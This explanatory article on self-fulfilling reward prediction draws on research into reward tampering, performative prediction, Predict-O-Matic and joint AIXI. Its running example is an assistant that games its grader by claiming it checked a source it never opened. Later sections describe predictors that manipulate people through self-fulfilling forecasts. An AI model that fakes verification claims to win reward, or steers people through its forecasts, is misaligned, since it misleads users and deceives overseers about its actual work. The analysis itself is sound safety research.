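# Self-fulfilling reward prediction: why a learner that predicts its own reward may reproduce the reward instead of earning it

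## What does it mean to reproduce a reward instead of earning it?

Self-fulfilling reward prediction is a failure that can occur when a machine learning system learns from a reward and also predicts that reward. The problem mostly arises in reinforcement learning, where a system acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself to score higher. The number stands in for something people want, such as a correct answer or a clean floor. If the system also models its own behaviour, its actions can make its reward predictions come true without producing what people wanted.

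Suppose a company trains an assistant to answer questions about its documents. It can't pay people to read every answer, so its engineers collect a few thousand human ratings and train a second model, the grader, to imitate them by scoring answers between 0 and 1. The raters liked answers whose writer had gone back to the source, and those answers often contained the sentence "I checked this against the original document". The grader can't tell from the answer whether the writer actually checked, but it learns that the sentence goes with high ratings. After enough training on the grader's scores, the assistant puts the sentence in nearly every answer, whether or not it opened the document.

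"Getting a high score" can refer to doing the task, predicting the score, or causing the score. The assistant does the task when it opens the document and answers correctly. It predicts the score when it estimates that an answer will get 0.9 with the stock sentence and 0.5 without it. It causes the score when it writes the sentence. A careful assistant that has no idea how the grader works can do the task without predicting anything, and an outside analyst could predict every score from the transcripts without causing any of them. The problem starts when the assistant uses its prediction to decide what to write and skips the task. It expects a 0.9, writes what a 0.9 answer looks like, and gets a 0.9. Because the prediction was accurate, comparing predictions with scores will not reveal that the assistant never opened the document.

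The *reward signal* is the number the assistant receives, and *task success* is what people wanted that number to measure. *Earning the reward* means getting the signal by doing the task. *Reproducing the reward* means bringing about the signal, or a prediction of it, without doing the task. The definition includes predictions because a system that generates text can write "all tests passed" into its own transcript when nobody has run a test. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) asks whether a capable enough agent will always find a shortcut to its reward signal that bypasses the objective its designers intended. The most extreme version is the "delusion box", a thought experiment in which an agent can rewrite its own inputs, but the assistant can reproduce its reward by writing one stock sentence.

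### Where the phrase comes from

The self-fulfilling prophecy is an idea from sociology. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an invented bank that is solvent until a false rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money. The withdrawals make the bank insolvent within two days, and anyone who spread the rumour can then cite the outcome as proof. Merton called this a "reign of error". *The Merton Myth is Bust* (Sutton, 2013) traced the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy", usually credited to Merton, to a passage translated from German in an 1841 issue of *Fraser's Magazine*.

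*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) gives a stricter definition that carries over well to machines. The belief must change the facts, not just the believer's reading of them, so that a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Some of the people involved must also get the causal order wrong. For example, a teacher who expects a student to excel teaches that student better, the student does well, and both attribute the result to talent.

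The assistant meets both criteria. Suppose the engineers could make it expect a 0.5. If it then writes what a 0.5 answer looks like and gets a 0.5, the expectation is causing the score. If the score stays at 0.9 anyway, the expectation only reflected the quality of the answer. Engineers who see accurate forecasts and high scores, and conclude that the assistant knows its job, get the causal order wrong, as the teacher did. King and Mertens (2023) argue in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* that automation makes the problems with such prophecies worse.

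"Self-fulfilling reward prediction" does not seem to be an established term for a learner predicting its own reward. The closest use in print comes from active inference, a theory that models agents as acting to make their observations match their expectations. *What is value* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012) replaced the policies of standard reinforcement learning with prior beliefs about the states an agent should occupy. *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference* (Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues, 2022) described action in this framework as "a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy", in which the agent predicts what state it will be in and then acts to produce the evidence. The theory treats this as the normal way to act, and an animal that "expects" to be full still has to find food to make the prediction come true.

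Writers on AI safety were discussing self-fulfilling prophecies of this sort by 2019. "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a story from October of that year, describes a prediction machine whose forecasts affect the world it forecasts. LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, lists the story on its index page *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*. More recently, "self-fulfilling prophecy" has also come to mean a different effect, in which language models learn from descriptions of misbehaving AI in their training text and then behave that way.

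### The loop and the models of it

The assistant's situation has a standard form. The learner sends out an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it; then the cycle repeats. For the assistant, the action is an answer, the observation is the user's next message, and the reward is the grader's score. An observation together with its reward is a *percept*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, give the usual notation. A history $h$ is the string of actions $a$ and percepts $e$ so far. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action after a given history, and an environment $\nu$ gives the probability of each percept after a given history and action. Multiply them together, step by step, and the result is the probability of the whole history:

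$$\nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t}) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi(a_i \mid h_{<i})\;\nu(e_i \mid h_{<i}\,a_i)$$

The $\pi$ factors describe the learner, and the $\nu$ factors describe everything else, including the grader. A *world-predicting model* estimates only the $\nu$ factors, which means it predicts what the learner will receive after a given action in a given situation. A *self-predicting model* estimates the $\pi$ factors as well. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) derives both kinds of factors from a single set of beliefs about the "universe". It calls the part that predicts actions the "self-model" and the part that predicts percepts the "environment model".

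Much of the classical theory leaves out the self-model. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent, treats its environment as outside itself. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) mention the common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating them. They then study a variant of AIXI in which the same rules must explain both its actions and its percepts.

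A *generative model* assigns probabilities to whole sequences and can generate new ones. A language model is a generative model of text. If the sequence is a history of the kind above, the rewards are symbols like any others in it, and the model learns to predict the score at step 12 in the same way that it learns to predict the user's message at step 12. Researchers often care less about single rewards than about the *return*, the total of future rewards with later ones counting for less.

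Rewards also differ in where they come from. An observed reward is a measurement from the environment, such as the score in a game or the reading on a dirt sensor. A learned reward is the output of a *reward model*, a function that engineers fit to people's judgements. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed building agents with a reward function learned from the user's feedback. The assistant's grader is a reward model. Either kind of reward can fail to track task success. A cleaning robot, for example, might cover its dirt sensor and get a good reading without cleaning. A reward model can also be wrong about answers unlike the ones its raters saw, or right about them for a bad reason, as with the stock sentence.

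### Updating, acting and fixed points

A Bayesian learner keeps a list of hypotheses, each with a probability. When new data arrive, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the data, then rescales the results so they sum to one. If two hypotheses start at 0.5 each, and one assigned the data a probability of 0.8 while the other assigned 0.4, their new probabilities are two thirds and one third. These new probabilities are the *posterior weights*.

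The rule gives more weight to hypotheses that accurately predict whatever counts as data. For a model that predicts the world, the data are percepts. If the hypotheses cover the whole history, the data also include the learner's own actions, and Wyeth and Hutter note that hypotheses favouring the actions the learner actually took then gain weight. A hypothesis can therefore gain weight by predicting the learner's next action well.

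A well-known mistake is for a learner to treat its own actions as evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) gives the example of a model that samples the sentence "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" and then takes this as evidence about the menu. The paper's solution is to treat actions as *interventions*, meaning that the learner set them itself, so they are not evidence about hidden facts.

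Proofs that a Bayesian learner comes to predict well usually require a *grain of truth*, which means that the true process is one of the learner's hypotheses. This condition is harder to satisfy when a learner predicts the consequences of its own future behaviour, because the true process then includes the learner, whose behaviour depends on its hypotheses. Kim and Lee describe this as a self-referential problem, and their own results require the condition.

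A learner can turn a model of its own outputs into behaviour by *sampling* from it. If the model gives probability 0.7 to an answer with the stock sentence, about 70% of the learner's answers will have the sentence. The learner can instead *choose the best* answer by working out the expected return of each possible answer and taking the highest. Then even a small edge, such as an expected score of 0.90 with the sentence against 0.89 without it, puts the sentence in every answer. A learner that chooses this way will follow the grader's mistakes as readily as its good judgements. A learner that samples isn't seeking reward, but it makes its model's predictions about its own behaviour true by acting them out, and each answer with the stock sentence adds another example of the sentence to the data.

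A *fixed point* is a prediction that is accurate once its own effect on the outcome is counted. If $R(\hat{y})$ is the outcome that follows when the prediction is $\hat{y}$, a fixed point is any $\hat{y}$ with $\hat{y} = R(\hat{y})$. For example, suppose $R(\hat{y}) = 0.2 + 0.6\hat{y}$. Predicting 0.9 produces 0.74, so that prediction is wrong, but predicting 0.5 produces 0.5, so 0.5 is a fixed point.

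*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on predictions that change outcomes, describes a result from the 1950s by Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon. If outcomes and predictions both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome varies continuously with the prediction, there is at least one fixed point, a prediction that equals the outcome it leads to. To see why, plot the outcome against the prediction in a square. An unbroken line from the left side to the right side has to touch the diagonal, where the outcome equals the prediction.

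A prediction that affects its target can make itself more accurate or less accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an example of each: a video recommendation makes people more likely to watch the video, while a forecast of light traffic draws drivers onto the road. Michael's *Introspective Forecasting* studies learners whose predictions become part of the states they later predict from, and proves that reliable prediction is impossible in general but possible under some conditions. *Predictors as Agents* describes a case with higher stakes, in which AI researchers consult a powerful predictor about whom to hire and which research to pursue. Their decisions then depend on its forecasts, so to be accurate it must output a fixed point, meaning a forecast that comes true when they act on it.

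The 1950s result shows that a fixed point exists, but not that it is unique or good. The assistant that writes to match its own expectation has at least two fixed points. It can expect 0.9, add the sentence and get 0.9, or it can expect 0.5, leave the sentence out and get 0.5. Both forecasts are perfectly accurate, so accuracy gives the assistant no reason to prefer either one, or to open the document.

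### Four conditions

With these terms in place, the problem comes down to a chain of four conditions:

1. The learner models its own outputs, as well as the world's response to them.
2. Those outputs affect the data the learner receives.
3. The learner keeps or discards its models according to how well they fit those data.
4. The reward is a signal inside the data.

The assistant meets all four conditions. It predicts its own answers, those answers determine the scores, training adjusts it on both, and the record gives each score as a number without showing whether anyone opened the document.

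None of this requires an unusual design. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) points out that further training on a model's own outputs is central to the methods that turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant. It also argues that this training benefits the models by repairing certain failures in systems that act by predicting what an agent would do. So the first three links are not faults in themselves. A self-model gives the learner more freedom in what it predicts. *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) observes that a learner that can predict the effects of its predictions can adjust them towards a goal, and that the possible products include "adaptive theories that will pass all tests".

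The four conditions also don't guarantee a bad result. A chess program meets all four if it predicts its own moves, trains on its own games, and receives a 1 for each win from a server that enforces the rules. But if the server is sound, the program can make "I will win" come true only by winning. The conditions make it possible for the learner to reproduce the reward, but it also needs a route to the signal that is easier than the task, or at least one that training finds first.

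Each proposed remedy is meant to remove one link. A designer can remove the first by leaving the learner's own actions out of what the model has to predict, and the second by keeping predictions away from anyone who might act on them. Removing the third means fitting the model only to data that its outputs could not have affected, and removing the fourth means defining the reward over the state of the world instead of the number received. The second link is the hardest to give up for a system like the assistant, because the company wants the assistant's answers to affect what people do.

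## How can a model that predicts itself beat a model that predicts the world?

When a Bayesian learner's own outputs count as data, a model that predicts them well can gain weight even if it predicts the world no better than the other models. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how fast this can happen.

Suppose that in each round, the assistant with the stock sentence either includes the sentence in its answer or leaves it out. Model W, a world-predicting model, contains nothing about the assistant's habits, so it gives each output a probability of 0.5. Model S, a self-predicting model, has learned those habits and gives a probability of 0.95 to the output the assistant actually makes. Both models give a probability of 0.8 to the reward that follows.

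| | Output made | Observed reward | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model W | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Model S | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.76 |

If the learner scores the models on outputs and rewards together, each ordinary round multiplies the odds in favour of S by 0.76/0.40, or 1.9. After ten such rounds the odds are $1.9^{10}$, about 613 to 1. When the assistant does something to which S assigned a probability of only 0.05, that round divides the odds by ten, but nine ordinary rounds and one such surprise still leave S ahead by about 32 to 1.

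S can beat W even if it is worse at predicting rewards. If S assigns the observed reward a probability of only 0.5, its joint score is 0.475 a round against 0.40 for W, and it leads by more than 5 to 1 after ten rounds. S keeps gaining on W as long as it assigns the observed reward a probability above about 0.42. A learner that then uses the leading model to predict which answers earn rewards will be using the wrong model.

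The result changes if the learner scores the models only on how well they predict the reward, given the output. In the original example, both models then score 0.8 every round and stay level. In the version where S is worse at predicting rewards, W leads by about 110 to 1 after ten rounds. The result therefore depends on whether the learner's own outputs count as data. They do in joint AIXI, the variant of AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter study.

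Scoring only the reward still doesn't guarantee that the true model wins, because the learner's actions determine which rewards it sees. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies an agent that acts on one model and switches to a rival when the rival fits the outcomes sufficiently better. Ba proved that a wrong model can persist against every rival, including the true one, if and only if the agent has some chance of settling into a self-confirming equilibrium, where its beliefs correctly predict the results of the actions it takes and those actions are the best ones according to its beliefs. For example, very pessimistic investors don't buy shares, so they never see the returns that would prove them wrong. Very optimistic investors do buy shares, and the returns show them their mistake. The pessimists must start out fairly confident, because Ba also showed that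 with a more open-minded prior, some rival can always replace the wrong model. An assistant that puts the stock sentence in every answer is like the pessimists, because it never sees a score for an answer without that sentence.

### Feedback from sampling

In the example so far, S described habits the assistant already had. Now suppose the assistant writes its answers by sampling from the two models in proportion to their weights, and S always gives the stock sentence a probability of 0.95. With equal weights, the sentence appears with probability 0.725. If S's weight rises to 0.9, it appears with probability 0.905. Increasing S's weight therefore makes its predictions come true more often, and each correct prediction increases its weight further.

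On average, the weights don't change, even though the process looks like it should run away in favour of S. Starting from equal weights, there is a 72.5% chance that the sentence appears and S's weight rises to about 0.655, and a 27.5% chance that it doesn't and S's weight falls to about 0.091. Weighted by their probabilities, these two results average exactly 0.5. The same is true at any starting weight, because samples from a Bayesian learner's own beliefs don't, on average, shift those beliefs in any particular direction. Individual runs do shift, and when they start from equal weights, half end with nearly all the weight on S and half with nearly all of it on W.

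S is favoured in advance only if something breaks this balance. This happens if the learner always writes the more probable answer instead of sampling. As long as S has any weight, the sentence is the more probable choice, so the learner writes it every round and S gains its factor of 1.9 each time. Even if S starts with a probability of one in a thousand, it overtakes W after eleven rounds. The balance also breaks if the world responds a little more reliably to one prediction than to another.

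### Kosoy's two-outcome model

Vanessa Kosoy gave a simple model of that second case in a reply to John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a LessWrong post about a machine whose forecasts affect events. In each round the machine predicts A or B by sampling from its beliefs. If it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time and B 1%. If it predicts B, B always happens. Each of the machine's hypotheses gives A a fixed chance of happening in every round, whatever the machine predicts, and the machine uses Bayes' rule to learn that chance.

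Let $f$ be the share of rounds in which the machine predicts B. B then happens in all of those rounds, and in 1% of the others:

$$f' = f + 0.01(1 - f)$$

If the machine predicts B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time. This is slightly more often than predicted, so the machine raises its estimate and predicts B more often. The same thing happens at any share below 1, so a machine that learns from frequencies can settle only at $f = 1$, where it predicts B every time and is right every time. The prior must give some probability to every range of possible chances, or the machine might be unable to reach that belief.

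The machine doesn't need to know that it has any influence. It ends up with a self-fulfilling prophecy without having a model of itself or a plan to make its forecasts come true. Its record shows no problem either. If its users would have preferred A, they could have had it in 99% of rounds by making the machine predict A.

The speed depends on what happens to old data. If the machine refits itself to a large new batch each time and discards the old one, the gap between $f$ and 1 shrinks by 1% per refit. Starting from one half, it predicts B more than 99% of the time after 390 refits. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses the same update in a more general form. A language model trains repeatedly on a mixture in which a share $\lambda$ comes from its own latest version and the rest comes from a source that doesn't change:

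$$P_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)P^* + \lambda P_t$$

Here $P_t$ is the model's distribution after $t$ rounds and $P^*$ is the distribution of the unchanging source. Kosoy's machine is the case where $\lambda = 0.99$ and $P^*$ assigns all probability to B. If $\lambda$ is 1, the model trains only on its own output, and under Hardt's equation its distribution doesn't change. With any fixed $\lambda$ below 1, the distribution converges to $P^*$, however small the share of outside data.

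If clicks on a website depend 90% on how the model ranks the items and 10% on their quality, retraining eventually settles on quality. Hardt presents this as mostly good news, but the mathematics requires only that the outside influence be steady, so retraining could also settle on something people don't want. For the assistant, the steady influence could be people checking whether it opened the document, or the grader's fondness for one sentence.

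Keeping the old data makes convergence extremely slow. Hardt shows that the gap then shrinks roughly as $t^{-s}$, where $s$ is the outside source's share of each new batch. With a share of 1%, halving the gap requires multiplying the number of rounds by $2^{100}$, a 31-digit number. Kosoy's Bayesian machine keeps all its data, so although it provably reaches B eventually, this would take too long for anyone to observe. The result matters in practice for systems that retrain mainly on recent outputs.

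Hardt proves that three successive versions of the model are enough to detect the feedback and measure its strength, as long as that strength stays constant. In Kosoy's example, the share of B goes from 0.5 to 0.505 to 0.50995. The second change is 0.99 times the first, so 99% of what the machine learns from is its own output.

### Predict-O-Matic and evolving to extinction

The machine in Maxwell's post comes from Abram Demski's 2019 story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", whose characters argue about what the machine will do. An intern points out that several different forecasts might each come true if announced, so the machine would have to choose between them. A mathematician replies that the learning algorithm only nudges outputs towards past observations, and could go in circles without settling on a prophecy. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*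 lists some of the problems the story raises, including self-fulfilling prophecies and a tendency to push the world towards whatever is easier to predict.

Demski has also described an opposing mechanism called "Bayesian evolving to extinction". Bayes' rule weighs hypotheses against one another, so a hypothesis can gain weight when the others predict badly, even if the learner as a whole gets worse at predicting. Demski imagines a system whose hypotheses are programs that can also write to a diagnostic log, which people read. A message that made the world more predictable would help every hypothesis about equally and leave their weights roughly unchanged. A hypothesis gains much more weight by writing a message that causes an event no other hypothesis expects.

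For example, suppose ten hypotheses have equal weight, and all of them predict ordinary events with probability 0.9. One of them prints a stock tip, and readers react by selling an obscure share. That hypothesis gave the sale a probability of 0.5, while the other nine each gave it 0.01. The sale raises the weight of the hypothesis that printed the tip from 10% to about 85%. But the system's combined forecast gave the sale a probability of about 0.06, far below its usual 0.9. The name comes from biology, where a gene that poisons the air for everyone, but harms its carriers slightly less, can spread while the species dies out.

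The argument doesn't require any hypothesis to have goals, but at least one must be able to affect the world. A textbook hypothesis is just a set of probabilities, so it can't print stock tips to the log. Demski answers that the log isn't essential, because predictions can also affect the world when people act on them, though this makes for a messier example. It is also unclear how far the argument applies to neural networks, where training adjusts one model instead of reweighting many. Demski mentions the idea that parts of a large network compete somewhat like hypotheses, but this is speculative. The argument is strongest for systems that keep many predictors and reweight them by their track record.

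### Learners that read the results of their own predictions

Most language models are trained by self-supervised learning, in which the model fills in hidden parts of a text. Usually the texts are fixed beforehand, so the model's guesses don't affect what it sees next. In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, Steven Byrnes (2019) asked what happens when a system's inputs depend on its earlier outputs. In his example, engineers ask a system to name a promising material for solar cells, then feed it journal articles about that material.

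Suppose the candidates are pyrite and hematite, and the articles about pyrite are strange and confusing while those about hematite are clear. A system that judges each candidate by how coherent the whole story is, including the articles that will follow, may answer "hematite" because it leads to clearer articles. It would then be choosing an answer partly for its effect on later inputs, although it was trained only to make good guesses.

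A commenter called interstice objected that a consistent set of probabilities wouldn't behave this way. Suppose the system gives pyrite a probability of 0.6, split equally among a thousand possible articles, and hematite 0.4, split equally between two. Each pyrite article then has a probability of 0.0006, and each hematite article has 0.2. The system outputs hematite if it picks the most probable article, but if it samples, it outputs pyrite 60% of the time, because the thousand small probabilities add up to 0.6.

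Byrnes accepted the logic but was not reassured by it. A practical system might use shortcuts, such as examining a few possible contexts and picking the most plausible, and those shortcuts can lead it to make this mistake. This is a reasonable engineering concern, but Byrnes had no experiment to support it, and the post leaves readers to work out whether real language models do this.

In the post's other example, the system learns to predict that if it prints a plea for help, claiming that it will suffer unless someone sends it zeros, its next inputs will be a long run of zeros. Suppose the plea has a probability of one in a million, and each of the next hundred zeros has a probability of 0.99. The whole sequence then has a probability of about 4 in 10 million. An ordinary passage of a hundred words, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of less than one in $10^{30}$, so a system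 that compares whole sequences would select the plea.

Here interstice replied that gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network in small steps towards the text that actually appeared. When the plea turns out to be a wrong guess, training makes it less likely, and the easily predicted zeros that follow don't cancel the correction. Engineers can enforce this separation with a stop-gradient, which blocks credit from flowing back along a chosen path. Byrnes answered that training could lead to manipulation without rewarding it directly. Training rewards looking for the wider context around the next word, and a system that has learned to do that may also take into account what its own output will bring about.

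### Does training choose among fixed points?

*Predictors as Agents* originally made a stronger claim, that a capable predictor would choose the self-fulfilling forecast on which it scores best. In its example, Bob suspects a colleague, Alice, and consults the predictor. If it predicts that Alice will denounce him, Bob spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her and she does. The predictor would favour whichever outcome was easier to predict.

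The essay's author later withdrew this argument. Suppose a generative model currently gives 70% of its samples to one self-fulfilling story and 30% to the other. The world then produces the stories in those same proportions, so training the model to match the world doesn't change them. Training may improve the model's account of each story, but it won't shift samples towards the easier one. The author expected simpler fixed points to end up with more weight because of the model's learning biases, not because the model searches for the best score.

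The withdrawal is right for a perfectly balanced case, and it agrees with the calculation for W and S, where the average weight never moved. In Kosoy's model, though, a 1% difference in how the world responds is enough to tip the balance. The learner's own biases can also tip it. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a result about chains of Bayesian learners, where each learns from data the previous one produced. If all the learners share the same prior and understand the data in the same way, the chain converges to that prior, whatever the first learner saw. Each new learner brings the prior in again, so the prior acts like Hardt's unchanging source.

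Selection shifts the balance faster. Suppose a filter keeps every sample of the 30% story but only half the samples of the 70% story. The 30% story's share rises to about 46% after one round of retraining and about 63% after two. Such filters are common practice. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) notes that self-evolving language models help produce their own training signal, because they influence which prompts and responses are generated and kept.

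The choice of filter matters a lot. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two language models over ten generations, each time on 50,000 passages written by the previous generation. They measured how systematically the form of the sentences matched their meaning. Without a filter, the measure rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping a random 70% of passages didn't prevent the decline, but keeping the 70% that scored best on tasks such as answering questions did. That filter selected for something useful, but one that selected for the stock sentence would presumably preserve it just as well.

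The training procedure can also create a preference that gradient descent alone would not. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had a learner predict two numbers in each round. Both averaged zero, so zero was the best guess for each in that round. But guessing above 0.5 for the second number made the first one less variable in the next round, which worsened the current score and improved the later one. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never guessed above 0.5. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often did guess above 0.5. The task and the scoring rule had not changed, but the training procedure now copied learners that had made their own later predictions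 easier.

A second test by Krueger and colleagues is even closer to the contest between W and S. A learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earned more in the current round, and cooperating raised the reward only in the next one, so a learner that counted only the current reward should have defected. Yet one such learner, using a standard method called Q-learning, kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Because it usually repeated its last move, its cooperative moves mostly came right after other cooperative moves, when rewards were higher. It credited the current move with a reward that the previous one had earned. Mistakenly treating its own action as evidence about the world was enough to keep it cooperating.

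### Does the predictor have to know itself?

Maxwell objected that a predictor may have no special knowledge of itself. A model doesn't understand its own code just because it runs on it, any more than people understand neurons because they have brains. When it makes a forecast, that forecast isn't yet among its inputs. If it tried to simulate itself in detail, the simulation would have to contain another simulation, and so on without end. In practice it would probably use a coarse description of itself, such as "this machine is usually right". Maxwell offered a hundred dollars to the first person who could explain clearly what would go wrong with such a machine.

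Kosoy's model is the most direct answer, since its machine has no self-model. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that Maxwell's case depends on how the machine learns. If it trains on a fixed record of past events, its predictions can't change the right answers. If it makes live predictions and trains on what happens next, versions that find self-fulfilling forecasts will score better. Maxwell agreed that the second setup was closer to reinforcement learning but said the post was about a different design. Evan Hubinger argued that a detailed self-model might appear anyway, because a network that uses the same machinery to predict and to represent its own predicting is simpler than one that stores everything twice. Maxwell doubted this, and they didn't resolve the disagreement.

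A month later, Maxwell described in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* several ways a coarse self-model could cause trouble. Suppose the machine builds a forecast like a story, revising any part that looks implausible, and one character is a predictor that has always been right. In the first draft, this predictor announces X. But announcing X would lead people to bring about something else, which would make the predictor wrong. The machine finds that implausible, so it changes the announcement, works out the new consequences, and repeats until the announcement and the outcome agree. It has then found a fixed point without recognising that the predictor is itself. The predictor could even be another company's product. Maxwell later conceded in the comments that the revisions might get stuck before reaching agreement.

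A reply to the original post showed that a crude self-model can be accurate because the machine uses it. Suppose the machine describes itself as a box that always gives whichever self-fulfilling answer leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks it how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. The true likelihood depends on how hard the owner works to protect the records, which depends on the machine's answer. A low number will make the owner give up on digital storage and switch to paper, which needs paperclips. The machine uses its crude description to work out what the box will say, and so gives the lowest number that would come true. The owner switches to paper, the digital records decay, and the machine's description of itself turns out to be correct.

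## What happens when an ideal learner predicts its own actions along with the world?

The contest between W and S involved two small models. AIXI, Hutter's ideal reward-maximising agent, weighs every environment that a computer could simulate and has unlimited time to calculate, so it is a good test of whether self-prediction still causes trouble when a learner has enough hypotheses and computing power. No computer can run AIXI, but its definition is simple enough for mathematicians to prove things about its behaviour.

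AIXI predicts the next percept by averaging the predictions of all its environments:

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}\,a_t) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}\,a_t)$$

Here $w(\nu \mid h_{<t})$ is the posterior weight of the environment $\nu$. At the start, an environment whose shortest description takes $K$ bits has a weight of $2^{-K}$. AIXI works through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected return.

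The action $a_t$ enters this formula only as an input, so only percepts change the weights. AIXI's total expected prediction error, over all time, is therefore at most the logarithm of one over the true hypothesis's starting weight, a guarantee that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* restates. For a starting weight of one in a million, the bound is about 20 bits. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, despite this guarantee, AIXI learns the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take.

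### Counting the action as evidence

The joint AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter study treats actions differently. Each hypothesis $\lambda$ describes the whole history and therefore gives the next action a probability too. The weights now change twice in every step, once when the percept arrives and once before that, when the learner acts:

$$w(\lambda \mid h_{<t}\,a_t) = w(\lambda \mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\lambda(a_t \mid h_{<t})}{\rho(a_t \mid h_{<t})}$$

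In this formula, $\rho$ is the weighted average of all the hypotheses. If a hypothesis gave the action a probability of 0.9 and the average was 0.45, that hypothesis's weight doubles before the world has responded. The learner then uses the new weights to predict the percept.

An invented example shows how this can affect a decision. Suppose the assistant with the stock sentence considers two possible worlds, each with its own kind of grader and a prediction about the assistant's habits.

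| | Chance that the assistant opens the document | Chance of a good score if it opens the document | Chance of a good score if it skips the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict grader | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Lenient grader | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Opening the document is never worse than skipping it, and with a strict grader it is much better. Suppose the two worlds start with equal weight and only percepts count as evidence. The assistant then expects a good score with probability 0.70 if it opens the document and 0.55 if it skips it, so it opens it.

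If the assistant treats its own actions as evidence, skipping the document raises the lenient world's weight from 0.5 to 0.89, because skipping is what it mostly does in that world. The expected chance of a good score after skipping is then 0.74. Opening the document is evidence for the strict world, which lowers the expected chance to 0.64. An assistant that looks one round ahead will therefore skip the document, because skipping is evidence that the grader is lenient.

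Suppose the grader is strict. Each time the assistant skips, the odds in favour of the lenient grader rise by a factor of 8. A bad score then cuts those odds by a factor of only 3.5, so even a round that ends badly leaves the assistant more convinced that the grader is lenient. After ten rounds with three good scores and seven bad ones, the mix a strict grader would produce, the odds are about 3 million to 1 in favour of the lenient grader. The scores alone would put the odds at about 340 to 1 in favour of the strict one.

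The example depends on two features of the hypotheses. One is that neither describes what is really happening, which is that the grader is strict and the assistant skips. If the assistant also considers a world where the grader is strict and the assistant skips 95% of the time, each round of skipping roughly doubles the odds of that world relative to the lenient one, so the assistant can't keep skipping forever while expecting high scores.

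The other feature is the table's correlation between the grader's character and the assistant's habits. If the assistant gave equal weight to all four combinations of grader and habit, skipping would be evidence about its habits but not about the grader. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves more generally that when the prior treats the policy and the environment as independent, a learner that plans optimally behaves exactly like one that doesn't count its actions as evidence. But the paper also proves that the natural prior for an ideal learner, which favours short descriptions, always makes the two dependent, because a world that contains similar parts, such as two copies of one program, takes fewer bits to describe.

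### The environment that copies the action

Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI on perhaps the simplest possible environment. At each step, the learner outputs 0 or 1, receives that number as its reward, and observes nothing else. A person would see the pattern within a few steps.

Joint AIXI's predictor can fail to learn to predict rewards correctly. Wyeth and Hutter proved this by adapting a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane. They showed that for some infinite sequence of actions, the predicted probability of the correct reward falls short of 1 by at least a fixed amount at infinitely many steps. The probabilities at each step multiply, so the probability of the whole run of correct rewards shrinks to zero.

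AIXI's predictor doesn't have this problem, because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses and gives every correct reward a probability of 1. The probability of the correct run therefore never falls below that environment's starting weight. One predictor *dominates* another if it always assigns at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the other assigns, and guarantees like the 20-bit limit depend on this property. Wyeth and Hutter use their example to prove that joint AIXI's predictor does not dominate AIXI's. They conjecture that AIXI's predictor does not dominate joint AIXI's either, because learning from actions should sometimes help.

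*Normalisation*, which rescales the probabilities of the possible next symbols so that they add up to 1, fixes part of the problem. They can add up to less than 1 because some programs in the universal mixture stop printing after a few symbols. Suppose the mixture gives 0.60 to the correct reward and 0.01 to the wrong one. The missing 0.39 belongs to programs that have stopped printing. Dividing both probabilities by their total, 0.61, raises the correct reward's probability to 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter proved that after normalisation, joint AIXI's predictor learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions the learner takes.

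The repair works in the copying environment because that environment is deterministic. Its success there shows that the original predictor failed because it reserved some probability for the history ending, which Leike and Hutter say one could read as the learner's death, and not because it expected the wrong reward. This is a real flaw, but it has little to do with a learner whose own predictions lead it to expect high rewards. Whether the repair also works in environments with an element of chance is still an open question, and Wyeth and Hutter think it is unlikely to.

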